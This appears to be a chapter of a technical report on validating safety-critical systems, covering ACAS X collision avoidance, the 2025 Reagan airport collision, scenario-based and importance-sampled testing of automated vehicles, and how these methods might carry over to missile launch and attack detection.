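Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States to build an encounter model, a statistical description of how two aircraft behave when they are close together. Katz and colleagues describe the steps.

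1. Search the radar tracks for pairs of aircraft that came near each other, and extract their altitudes, speeds, climb rates and similar variables.
2. Fit a Bayesian network, a model of which variables depend on which, to the start of each encounter. It captures, for example, that higher aircraft tend to fly faster.
3. Fit a second network to the changes from one moment to the next.
4. Draw a new starting situation from the first network and use the second to move both aircraft forward in time.

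The encounter model can generate millions of simulated encounters, some of which end in collisions. It needs only data on ordinary traffic, because most collisions result from ordinary movements that happen to bring two aircraft to the same place at the same time. SMOTE would need recorded collisions, because it creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones.

### Choosing an advisory by working backwards

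The engineers then wrote collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions under uncertainty. It has four parts:

- **States.** For vertical advisories, a state consists of the height difference between the aircraft, the climb rate of each, the previous advisory and the time until they are horizontally close.
- **Actions.** The system can stay silent or issue one of 16 advisories, which *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists.
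- **Transitions.** Each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. The other aircraft accelerates at random, and the pilot's response time varies.
- **Costs.** A near-collision has a very large cost. An advisory has a small one, and strengthening or reversing it costs extra.

Dynamic programming finds the action with the lowest expected penalty in every state by working backwards from the moment of possible collision. Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory a penalty of 10 (invented numbers). Another aircraft is approaching at the same height. If the system waits a few seconds and the other aircraft is still level, an advisory at that point would leave a 6% chance of a near-collision, for an expected penalty of 10 + 0.06 × 1,000 = 70. Issuing no advisory would carry a much higher expected penalty, so the program records 70 for that later state.

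It then moves back to the present. An advisory now leaves a 2% chance of a near-collision, so its expected penalty is 10 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 30. If there is a 70% chance that the other aircraft will soon climb or descend out of the way, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.3 × 70 = 21, so the system should wait. If that chance is only 40%, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.6 × 70 = 42, so the system should alert now. The real ACAS X table also delays alerts in this way when two aircraft are at nearly the same height, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

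The full problem has as many as 10 million states, but in 2012 a desktop computer could solve it in about ten minutes. The resulting table took up 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates once a second how likely each state is and uses those probabilities to average the table's penalties for each action. It then adds penalties for a few special cases, for example to discourage descending near the ground, and picks the action with the lowest total penalty.

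This is optimisation and involves no learning from labelled collisions. The table gives the best advice for the movements and penalties its designers specified, so its advice may be poor if they specified them badly.

### The risk ratio

Engineers measure safety by near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten is thought to end in an actual collision. The main measure is the risk ratio:

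risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with the system / probability without it

A ratio of 0.1 means the system prevents nine in ten near-collisions, after subtracting any its own advice causes. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) gives the full formula, which weights each simulated encounter by how often that type of encounter occurs in real traffic.

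The weights matter a great deal. Suppose 99% of encounters are routine and 1% involve a pilot's blunder. The system cuts the chance of a near-collision from 1% to 0.05% in routine encounters, but only from 10% to 5% after a blunder. The risk ratio is

(0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 5%) / (0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10%) ≈ 0.09

If blunders make up 10% of encounters, the same system has a risk ratio of 0.29, more than three times as high.

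In simulations, Kochenderfer and colleagues found a risk ratio of 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for an early version of ACAS X, a reduction of 46%. Their text gives the reduction as 47% in one place and 54% in another, but the 54% seems to be the share of risk that remained. They also report 40% fewer alerts overall with ACAS X. The table shows the number of alerts in three kinds of routine encounter.

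| Routine encounter | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 500 feet apart in height | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Aircraft 1,000 feet apart in height | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

The designers left parallel approaches, in which two aircraft fly side by side to neighbouring runways, out of the model they used to optimise the table. The system therefore treated these aircraft as a threat to each other, and alerts on parallel approaches rose by more than a third. Engineers found the error before any passenger flew with the system because they also tested it on separate models and on more than 100,000 recorded encounters that had triggered TCAS.

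Simulation also lets engineers reject bad ideas at little expense. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* tested a version that advised aircraft to speed up or slow down. Used alone, these speed advisories had a risk ratio 6 to 69 times that of advisories to turn, climb or descend.

Flight tests had a smaller role. The team flew 279 scripted encounters with the airliner version, ACAS Xa, and then evaluated it for nine months on flights across the United States. By the rule of three, even 279 encounters without a failure would have shown only that the failure rate was likely below about 1%. The team used the scripted flights mainly to check the simulator and gather pilots' reactions. The nine-month evaluation led to changes in the traffic advisories and the tracking software.

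### Searching for the likeliest failure

Random simulation is a slow way to find the failures of a good system. If one encounter in a billion ends in a near-collision, engineers have to simulate billions to estimate the rate. They can sample dangerous encounters more often and then correct the estimate for the oversampling, as developers of automated vehicles also do. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most probable way for the system to fail.

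*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) sets a second program against the collision avoidance system. At each step of a simulated encounter, this adversary chooses the disturbances, such as a change in the other aircraft's course or a slow response from a pilot. It learns by reinforcement, repeating the encounter many times and favouring choices that earned a high reward:

- at each step, log p, where p is the probability of the chosen disturbance;
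- at the end, a bonus if there was a near-collision;
- otherwise, a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.

The penalty guides the adversary towards closer and closer passes. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so once the adversary can cause near-collisions, it earns the highest reward for the most likely one. Suppose one near-collision requires a violent manoeuvre that has a probability of 1 in a million, and another requires three mild disturbances that each have a probability of 1 in 20. The second has a probability of 1 in 8,000, so it is 125 times as likely, and engineers should fix it first.

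The search found near-collisions that a prototype of ACAS X failed to prevent, although ACAS X had a lower risk ratio than TCAS in the simulations by Kochenderfer and colleagues. A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and rewards the adversary for encounters in which only one fails, so engineers can check whether a new version introduces new weaknesses. Neither search can rule out a more likely failure than the ones it finds, and both depend on the simulator's probabilities.

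### Neural networks in the drone version

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, uses tables that take up several gigabytes. This is too much for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the tables. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes a set of 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Together they have about 600,000 weights, which fit into less than three megabytes. The rarity of dangerous encounters does not hinder this training, because the tables contain a correct answer for every state, including the most dangerous ones.

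A network can still give a wrong answer for inputs that fall between the points on which it was trained. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a whole range of inputs at once. Katz and colleagues give the example of proving that a network will always advise an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are level and the other one is below. But a proof about single answers does not show that a series of them keeps two aircraft apart. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed whole encounters and found that the networks could allow a collision even with perfect sensors, immediate compliance with their advice and another aircraft that flew straight.

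One remedy is to combine the networks with a lookup table whose answers are provably correct. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) develops this design and sets out the evidence a regulator would need to approve it.

### Near-misses at Reagan airport

Aviation also learns from precursors, events that have the same causes as an accident but stop short of one. They help because

accident rate = precursor rate × probability that a precursor becomes an accident

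Near-misses are common enough to count, but the second factor is harder to estimate. The collision near Washington's Reagan airport shows what can happen when nobody combines the two.

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was following a route that passed under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter at the route's maximum altitude might be only 75 feet below a landing jet. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, counted how often aircraft had come close to each other before the collision. The table draws on the board's analysis, as given by its chairwoman, Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, and on a news report by KBIA (2025), a public radio station.

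| Event near the airport | Period | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet of height | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 |
| Helicopter on one of two river routes within 1,000 feet of an airplane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 66 |
| TCAS resolution advisory | April 2023 to March 2025 | 15 |
| Helicopter on one of two river routes within 500 feet of an airplane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 |
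| Airplane and helicopter within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet of height | October 2021 to December 2024 | 2.2 |

The absence of collisions in those 39 months from October 2021 was weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, it was compatible with a rate as high as one collision every 13 months. A simple geometric model gives a rough estimate of the risk from the 85 events in the last row. Suppose the helicopter in each event was equally likely to pass anywhere in a window 3,000 feet wide and 400 feet high, centred on the jet. Judging by the size of the aircraft, they would collide if the helicopter passed through a central area about 130 feet wide and 40 feet high, which is 1/230 of the window. The 85 events would then imply about 0.37 collisions in 39 months, or one every nine years. This is an illustration, not an NTSB estimate. Pilots who see each other steer apart, which lowers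 the risk, while a route that brings aircraft to similar heights raises it. But even a crude calculation could have shown that the route needed urgent attention.

An FAA system automatically flagged 874 potentially risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of the 874 as a near mid-air collision. After a near-collision in the same area in 2013, a group that included the airport's controllers had proposed moving or removing the route, without success. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because its chart specification reserved such markings for hazards on the ground. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to review the available data and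 act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. The FAA removed that section of the route six weeks after the collision.

TCAS worked as designed but did not prevent the accident. It gave the jet's pilots a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact, but its designers had disabled resolution advisories below 900 feet during descent, partly to avoid nuisance alerts. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. ACAS Xa has the same 900-foot limit. Homendy reports that in the NTSB's simulations of the accident, letting ACAS Xa give resolution advisories down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near-collision by more than 90%. A helicopter version still in development would have cut the risk by more than half without that change.

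### How much reliability can testing show?

Aviation has often required critical software to have a failure probability of about one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to confirm this by testing. Such a program fails on average once in 10 billion hours, which is more than a million years for a single copy. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

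They also considered predicting reliability from the rate at which programmers find and fix faults. In data from six programs, finding the last fault that mattered would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Running several separately written programs together does not solve the problem either, because nobody can show by testing that they fail independently at such low rates.

Engineers can measure the safety of ACAS X in simulation because the system only has to prevent perhaps 90% or 95% of the near-collisions that remain after airspace design and air traffic control have kept most aircraft apart. A few thousand simulated near-collisions are enough to measure a 5% failure rate. The very low overall collision rate comes from several layers of protection, and the Reagan accident happened where several were weak at once.

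Regulators have not yet settled what evidence they will require for machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for applications that assist people or work alongside them. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025). AS6983, an industry standard for developing machine-learning systems, was still forthcoming in August 2026, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours starting with low-risk uses and distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. The roadmap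 does not set certification requirements.

### Launch detection

Launch detection has the recorded tracks and known physics that an encounter model needs. Engineers could fit a model to archived launches and false tracks, then vary the missile type, launch site, cloud cover and sensor noise to simulate launches that the archive lacks. They could check the simulated launches against new real ones, much as the ACAS X team checked its simulator against flight tests.

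Dynamic programming could also improve the timing of alerts. Every few seconds, a filter for false tracks has to decide whether to show a track to an operator, discard it or wait for more data. Unlike a fixed threshold, a table of penalties for each choice can account for the value of waiting when the next few seconds of data will probably show whether the track is real. The Space Force can estimate the main inputs, which are the operator's time, the harm from delay and how quickly real and false tracks diverge.

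The parallel approaches suggest that such a model could omit important cases. If its designers leave out salvos because peacetime launches come one at a time, the table may handle salvos badly. Engineers might also suppress alerts from an area full of gas flares, a restriction similar to the 900-foot limit in TCAS. This would reduce false alarms but hide a real launch from the same area. If few recorded launches came from there, recall measured over the whole archive would barely change, so engineers should report recall separately for every area where they have suppressed alerts.

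Near-misses are useful here as well, because a real launch that the filter barely kept has much in common with one it would lose. Five or six real launches a month yield few misses, but every launch has a score, and a steady fall in those scores would show that the filter was getting worse before it lost a launch.

### Attack detection

Physics can describe how each missile in a nuclear attack would fly, but there are no records of attack plans comparable to air traffic records. Experts would have to supply the number of missiles, their targets, the order of launch and any jamming. Aviation engineers similarly rely on experts to model new kinds of aircraft, such as air taxis, when data are scarce. They can correct those models once the aircraft start flying, but nobody could correct an attack model with data from a real attack before a war.

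Any risk ratio for attack detection would be unreliable because it depends on how common each scenario is, which nobody knows for nuclear attacks. In the worked example, raising the share of blunders from 1% to 10% tripled the ratio without any change to the system. A developer could honestly report how a detector performs in each scenario, but an average over all of them would depend on invented weights. ACAS X also assumes that the other aircraft moves partly at random and is not trying to hit anyone, and these assumptions don't hold for an attacker.

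Butler and Finelli's calculation has an exception for systems that rarely receive new inputs. If an input arrives only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing takes 16 days instead of a million years. The exception seems to help with attack detectors, because demands on them are even rarer and developers could run millions of simulated attacks in a short time. The result would be valid only if real attacks resembled the simulated ones, which more computing time cannot establish. The exception does not apply to false alarms, because the detector assesses new sensor data continuously. Confirming a false-alarm limit of 0.1% a year would still take about 3,000 years.

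In aviation, a near-miss is a precursor of a collision because chance alone could have made it one, for example if one aircraft had been a hundred feet to the side. A test launch is not a precursor of an attack in this sense, because an attack requires someone to decide to attack. The number of tests is therefore of little use in estimating how likely an attack is.

False alarms can lead to a different disaster, a nuclear war started by mistake. A false track can trigger an alarm at a command centre, the alarm can reach national leaders, and they can decide to launch. The early steps happen often enough to count, and making them rarer probably makes a mistaken launch less likely. But no leader has ever launched on a false alarm, and no geometric model can estimate the probability that one would.

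Adaptive stress testing suits false alarms better than real attacks. Engineers could define the failure as a false attack alarm and let the search algorithm combine sensor faults, unusual sunlight, software errors and data from training exercises fed into the live system. Maintenance logs would give rough probabilities for many of these. The search would show which combination of ordinary faults is most likely to produce a convincing false attack. Warning centres could also log each serious false alarm by objective measures, such as how long it lasted, how many sensors agreed and how senior an officer it reached. To avoid what happened at Reagan National Airport, they would have to decide in advance which events require a change to the system and who has to make it.

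## Scenario-based testing of automated vehicles

Automated cars drive among real hazards every day, so a manufacturer could simply count miles until the record proves a car safe. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles that would take. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, n miles without a death put the upper bound on the death rate at 3/n, so a car matches human drivers, with 95% confidence, when

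3/n = 1.09 / 100,000,000

n ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 274 million miles. Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because the calculation assumes that nobody dies. After one death, the upper bound is about 4.7/n and the requirement rises to roughly 435 million miles. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes far more miles, because two similar rates are hard to tell apart. Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

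In a discussion reproduced by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out that the inference also assumes that the system and the way it is used stay the same throughout. But developers update their software far more often than every 12.5 years.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

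| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance alone can't explain the gap, even with so few crashes. If the human rate is taken as exact, a 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%.

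*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), supports the general result. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Researchers read the crash reports and kept only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. On that measure, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

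Waymo's record now supports the claim that its cars injure fewer people per mile than the average human driver on the surface streets of these five areas, but it does not yet support a claim about deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles for that, although the total is close to 275 million miles. The record does contain a death. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo was hardly to blame, but the crash counts in the comparison because the human death rate also includes crashes regardless of fault.

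The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too little on them, and snow, which these cities seldom get. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for them. Waymo also pools data from many versions of its software, so the results describe the current version only if it is at least as good as the earlier ones.

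Empty cars might explain part of the fall in injuries. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that deployed an airbag fell by as much as injuries did. This is a good reply, since empty seats could not reduce airbag deployments.

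All of these miles came after Waymo had removed the human driver. Kalra and Paddock's argument was about whether to remove the driver, and mileage still comes too late to inform that decision. Developers therefore test cars in situations they choose.

### From a sentence to a single run

A scenario is a specified course of events. Engineers usually describe it at three levels of detail, a scheme that the German research project PEGASUS did much to spread. From 2016 to 2019, the project's 17 partners from industry and research studied how to approve a car that drives itself on motorways.

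A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as "a slower car moves into the automated car's lane close ahead", which engineers call a cut-in. A logical scenario expresses that description as parameters, each with a range of values and preferably a record of how often each value occurs in traffic. A concrete scenario has a single value for every parameter, so a simulator or a test driver can run it. The ranges below are invented for illustration.

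| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 80–130 km/h | 108 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 60–120 km/h | 72 km/h |
| Gap when the other car enters the lane | 5–100 m | 25 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2–8 s | 4 s |
| Road surface | dry, wet or icy | dry |

Suppose the automated car takes one second to react, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, while the other car keeps its speed. The automated car starts out 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, faster than the other car. It closes 10 metres before it starts to brake and another 10²/(2 × 6) = 8.3 metres while it slows to the other car's speed, so it needs a gap of about 18.3 metres. The automated car avoids a crash in the concrete scenario in the table, but with a gap of 15 metres it would hit the other car.

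PEGASUS drew its parameter ranges from recorded traffic and accident data, then ran the concrete scenarios in simulation, on test tracks and on roads. It described each scene in layers: the road and its signs, roadworks and other temporary changes, moving objects, weather, and digital signals. The layers help engineers notice what they have left out. A missile-warning scenario could have similar layers for the launch site, the missile, the weather, the sensors and the communications between them.

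Adding parameters soon produces too many concrete scenarios to test them all. If each of five parameters can take ten values, there are 100,000 combinations, and ten parameters give 10 billion. Engineers therefore have to sample the scenarios, and how they choose the sample determines what they can conclude from the results.

### The standards and the UN rules of 2026

Two international standards guide the choice of scenarios. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers should make the known hazardous scenarios safe and search for unknown hazardous ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

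ISO 34502, also from 2022, sets out a method for finding critical scenarios on motorways. It groups them by whether the disturbance impairs the car's perception (such as glare), comes from other traffic (such as a cut-in), or affects the car's control (such as a gust of wind). The criteria are whether a situation is reasonably foreseeable and whether a competent, careful driver could have prevented a crash. In the cut-in above, a careful driver who reacts and brakes as fast as the automated car would crash at 15 metres but not at 25, so only a crash at 25 metres would count against the car.

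In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human and virtual test tools to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They consist of a Global Technical Regulation, which countries can turn into national law, and UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, but countries have six months to object to Regulation No. 185, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026), so it can be adopted in early 2027 at the earliest.

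According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough. They must also monitor the cars in service. *ADS* reports that a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said the rules rely more on this evidence than on strict tests with pass marks. An approval will therefore depend heavily on which scenarios the manufacturer chose and how well the authority questions that choice. The European Union already required evidence about "the relevant scenarios" under rules from 2022, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended in March.

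### Importance sampling

To calculate a crash rate from pass/fail scenario results, engineers also need the exposure distribution, which is how often each scenario occurs in the real world. If p(x) is the real-world frequency of scenario x, and F(x) is 1 if the car crashes in that scenario and 0 if it does not, the crash rate is the sum of p(x) × F(x) over all scenarios.

Drawing scenarios at their real frequencies would give the right answer, but nearly all the runs would be uneventful. Importance sampling draws them from another distribution, q(x), that contains more dangerous ones. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

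crash rate = Σ p(x) × F(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × F(x)

So engineers can run N scenarios drawn from q, weight each crash by p(x)/q(x), add up the weights and divide by N. A crash in a scenario tested 500 times as often as it really occurs counts as 1/500 of a crash.

Suppose one cut-in in a thousand is very close, and the car crashes in 2% of the close ones and in none of the others. The real crash rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or one in 50,000 cut-ins. Estimating that rate to within about 20% requires observing around 100 crashes, which takes 5 million runs if close cut-ins are as rare in testing as on the road.

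Now they make half of all test runs close cut-ins. In 10,000 runs there are 5,000 close ones, and about 100 of those end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, which gives

100 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00002

This is again one in 50,000, with the same precision and 500 times fewer runs.

The method can go badly wrong if the engineers misjudge where the danger lies. Suppose the car also crashes in one in 100,000 ordinary cut-ins, perhaps because of a rare software fault. Ordinary cut-ins are so common that this raises the real crash rate from 2 to 3 in 100,000. There is about a 95% chance that none of the 5,000 ordinary test runs contains such a crash, in which case the estimate stays at 2 in 100,000. If one does occur, its weight of almost 2 pushes the estimate to about 22 in 100,000, about seven times the real rate. If the engineers never test a kind of scenario, its crashes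 cannot appear in the estimate, however many runs they do.

### Feng's adversarial traffic

A whole drive is harder to sample than one cut-in, because other vehicles make decisions at every moment and the weights multiply. Over 100 moments, a weight of 1.1 at each moment gives a total of about 14,000, while a weight of 0.9 gives about 0.00003. A few enormous weights then dominate the estimate and make it useless.

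Feng and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), reduced this problem by altering simulated traffic only at critical moments. The surrounding vehicles were modelled on recorded traffic. They trained a neural network to set when one of these vehicles might do something dangerous, such as cut in, and with what probability. At all other moments the vehicles behaved normally, so those moments had a weight of 1.

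Training that network was itself a rare-event problem, because most moments in a drive contain no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones, so every training step contained useful information. This resembles undersampling, but the weights preserve the real frequencies.

Researchers tested the method with a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks. As the car drove, its software received simulated vehicles as if they were on the track. Evaluating the car's safety took 1,000 to 100,000 times less driving with this method than in ordinary traffic. That reduction would cut 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000.

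The speed-up applies to crashes in the simulated traffic. If real drivers cut in more often than simulated ones, the method gives a precise estimate of the wrong crash rate. It also uses only the behaviours the researchers built into the model, so it finds dangerous combinations of known manoeuvres much faster than it finds a new kind of manoeuvre.

### Learned world simulators

In traditional simulators, programmers build every street and vehicle. A learned world simulator, or world model, is a neural network trained on recordings of real driving. It predicts what the sensors would detect next, given what the car does, and feeds that prediction back to the driving software. The British company Wayve presented two such models in 2025, GAIA-2 and GAIA-3. GAIA-3 can replay a recorded drive with the automated car on a different path and the rest of the scene unchanged, which can turn an uneventful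 recording into a near-collision.

In February 2026 Waymo presented a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses). Engineers can request scenes that Waymo's cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado, because Genie 3 was trained on a much wider range of video than driving records alone.

These simulators make unusual scenarios much easier to create, but they do not supply p(x). A model's ability to generate a tornado is no evidence of how many drives encounter one. How often the model generates rare scenes unprompted reflects its training videos, which overrepresent remarkable events because people are far more likely to film them than dull ones. Engineers still have to take the weights from traffic records, weather statistics or another outside source.

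### Objections and replies

Critics of scenario testing object that it covers only the situations on the list. A car could pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody imagined. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, from a company that sells testing software, quotes the UN regulation's definition of coverage as the degree to which scenarios "sufficiently incorporate driving situations", but the definition doesn't specify what is sufficient. An engineer can show that the tests cover every gap from 5 to 100 metres, but this kind of measure can't detect a parameter missing from the list.

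Supporters reply that the list of scenarios grows. Cars in service record new situations and add them to the test library, which is one reason the UN rules require monitoring. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and ran its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because these scenarios come from real events, they don't depend on what engineers can imagine. However, they are biased towards crashes that humans have, and omit mistakes that only a computer would make.

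Simulations also differ from real driving. In the cut-in example, suppose the simulated camera lets the software detect the other car half a second sooner than a real camera would. The automated car would then seem to need a gap of 13.3 metres instead of 18.3, and every cut-in between those distances would pass in simulation but end in a crash on the road. Engineers can discover such errors by running the same concrete scenarios on a test track, where they can stage them safely, and comparing the results. A June 2026 proposal to amend the UN rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers document the limits of each simulation tool.

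The hardest part is estimating how often each scenario occurs. If very close cut-ins make up 0.3% of cut-ins instead of 0.1%, the crash rate in the worked example triples. Car fleets record enough cut-ins to tell these rates apart, since 100,000 recordings would include about 100 very close ones at the lower rate. Getting 100 examples of a combination of conditions that occurs once in a million cut-ins would take 100 million recordings. Engineers often estimate the frequency of such combinations by multiplying the separate frequencies of rain, darkness and a close gap as if they were unrelated, but the result can be far off if people drive differently in rain.

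The best reply is that a developer can check the forecast afterwards. If simulation predicts three serious crashes in the next 100 million miles and 12 occur, something is wrong with the scenarios, the simulator or p(x), and engineers can look for the error, though only after people have been injured. Waymo describes its fleet data as this kind of check on the judgements it makes before release.

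### Launch detection

Scenario-based testing is suitable for launch detection because engineers can roughly estimate p(x), the probability of each scenario, from the archive. They can simulate difficult combinations of missile, weather and sensor angle more often than they occur, then use that estimate to weight the results to match real frequencies.

Five or six real launches a month add up to about 700 in ten years. Suppose 14 of them, or 2%, were short-range missiles under thick cloud, and simulation shows that a filter for false tracks loses 10% of such launches. They would then add 0.2 percentage points to the filter's overall loss rate. Fourteen cases are compatible with a true share between about 1.1% and 3.4%, so the contribution could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.34 points. That range is narrow enough to decide whether the problem is worth fixing, and each new year of launches narrows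 it further.

The test results also remain useful when the mix of launches changes. If most launches in a war are short-range missiles, engineers can reweight the old results and get a new loss rate within minutes, without rerunning simulations. This works only for kinds of launch that the tests included, so salvos would need their own scenarios.

### Attack detection

A scenario library would still be worth having for attack detection because it can expose faults. If a detector recognises a simulated attack by 200 missiles but fails when one satellite drops out, its developers have found a fault to fix without needing to know how likely that attack is. The library also prevents old faults from returning, because each new version has to pass the scenarios that earlier versions failed.

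Scenario-based testing cannot give a real-world miss rate. In an example where all the numbers are invented, developers test two versions of a detector on four kinds of attack, with 1,000 simulated runs of each.

| Kind of attack | Missed by version 1 | Missed by version 2 | Assumed mix A | Assumed mix B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of missiles from known silos | 0.1% | 2% | 90% | 10% |
| Fewer than five missiles | 4% | 3% | 5% | 30% |
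| Low-flying missiles from submarines | 15% | 10% | 4% | 20% |
| Any attack that begins with jamming | 40% | 25% | 1% | 40% |

Each kind makes up a quarter of the tests, so q is 25% throughout. Under mix A, a missed silo attack has a weight of 0.90/0.25 = 3.6 and a missed attack with jamming has a weight of 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. Version 1 missed 1, 40, 150 and 400 runs, in the order of the table. Its miss rate is therefore

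(1 × 3.6 + 40 × 0.2 + 150 × 0.16 + 400 × 0.04) / 4,000 = 1.3%

Under mix B the weights are 0.4, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.6, and the same 591 misses give

(1 × 0.4 + 40 × 1.2 + 150 × 0.8 + 400 × 1.6) / 4,000 = 20.2%

The detector and the tests are the same for both mixes. A strategist who expects an all-out strike from silos would choose something like mix A, and one who expects an enemy to blind the sensors first would choose mix B. For cars, recorded traffic would settle the dispute. Here there are no recorded attacks, and the frequencies depend partly on what an attacker decides to do after studying the defence. More runs would make both numbers more precise but would not narrow the gap between them.

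Which version is better can also depend on the mix. Version 2 misses 2.6% of attacks under mix A, twice version 1's rate, but 13.1% under mix B, much lower than version 1's. Developers can call one version better without assuming any frequencies only if it does at least as well against every kind of attack. Version 2 would meet that condition if its makers could fix its performance against silo attacks. When neither version meets it, the buyer has to decide which attacks matter most, and the supplier should not hide that decision in an average.

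Unless we assume how common each kind of attack is, the results for version 1 show only that its overall miss rate across these four kinds lies between 0.1% and 40%. Its miss rate for a fifth kind, which nobody simulated, could be anything from 0 to 100%.

False alarms are easier to study this way, because maintenance logs give rough probabilities, p(x), for many of their causes. Developers could simulate those causes more often than they occur, weight the results to correct for this, and estimate how many false attack alarms the causes would produce each year. They could then compare this estimate with the number of false alarms in shadow operation.

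## Long-tail failures in driving and in missile warning

After a failure, engineers can find the cause, fix it and add the situation to their tests. In most branches of engineering, this steadily makes a system safer. It works much less well when the failures come from a long tail, meaning many kinds of situation that are each very rare but not very rare when taken together.

### Koopman's two examples

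In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, uses two hypothetical examples to explain the problem. In both, an automated car has an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Its developers test it for a billion miles, record about 1,000 surprises and fix the cause of each one.

| | Few causes | Many causes |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
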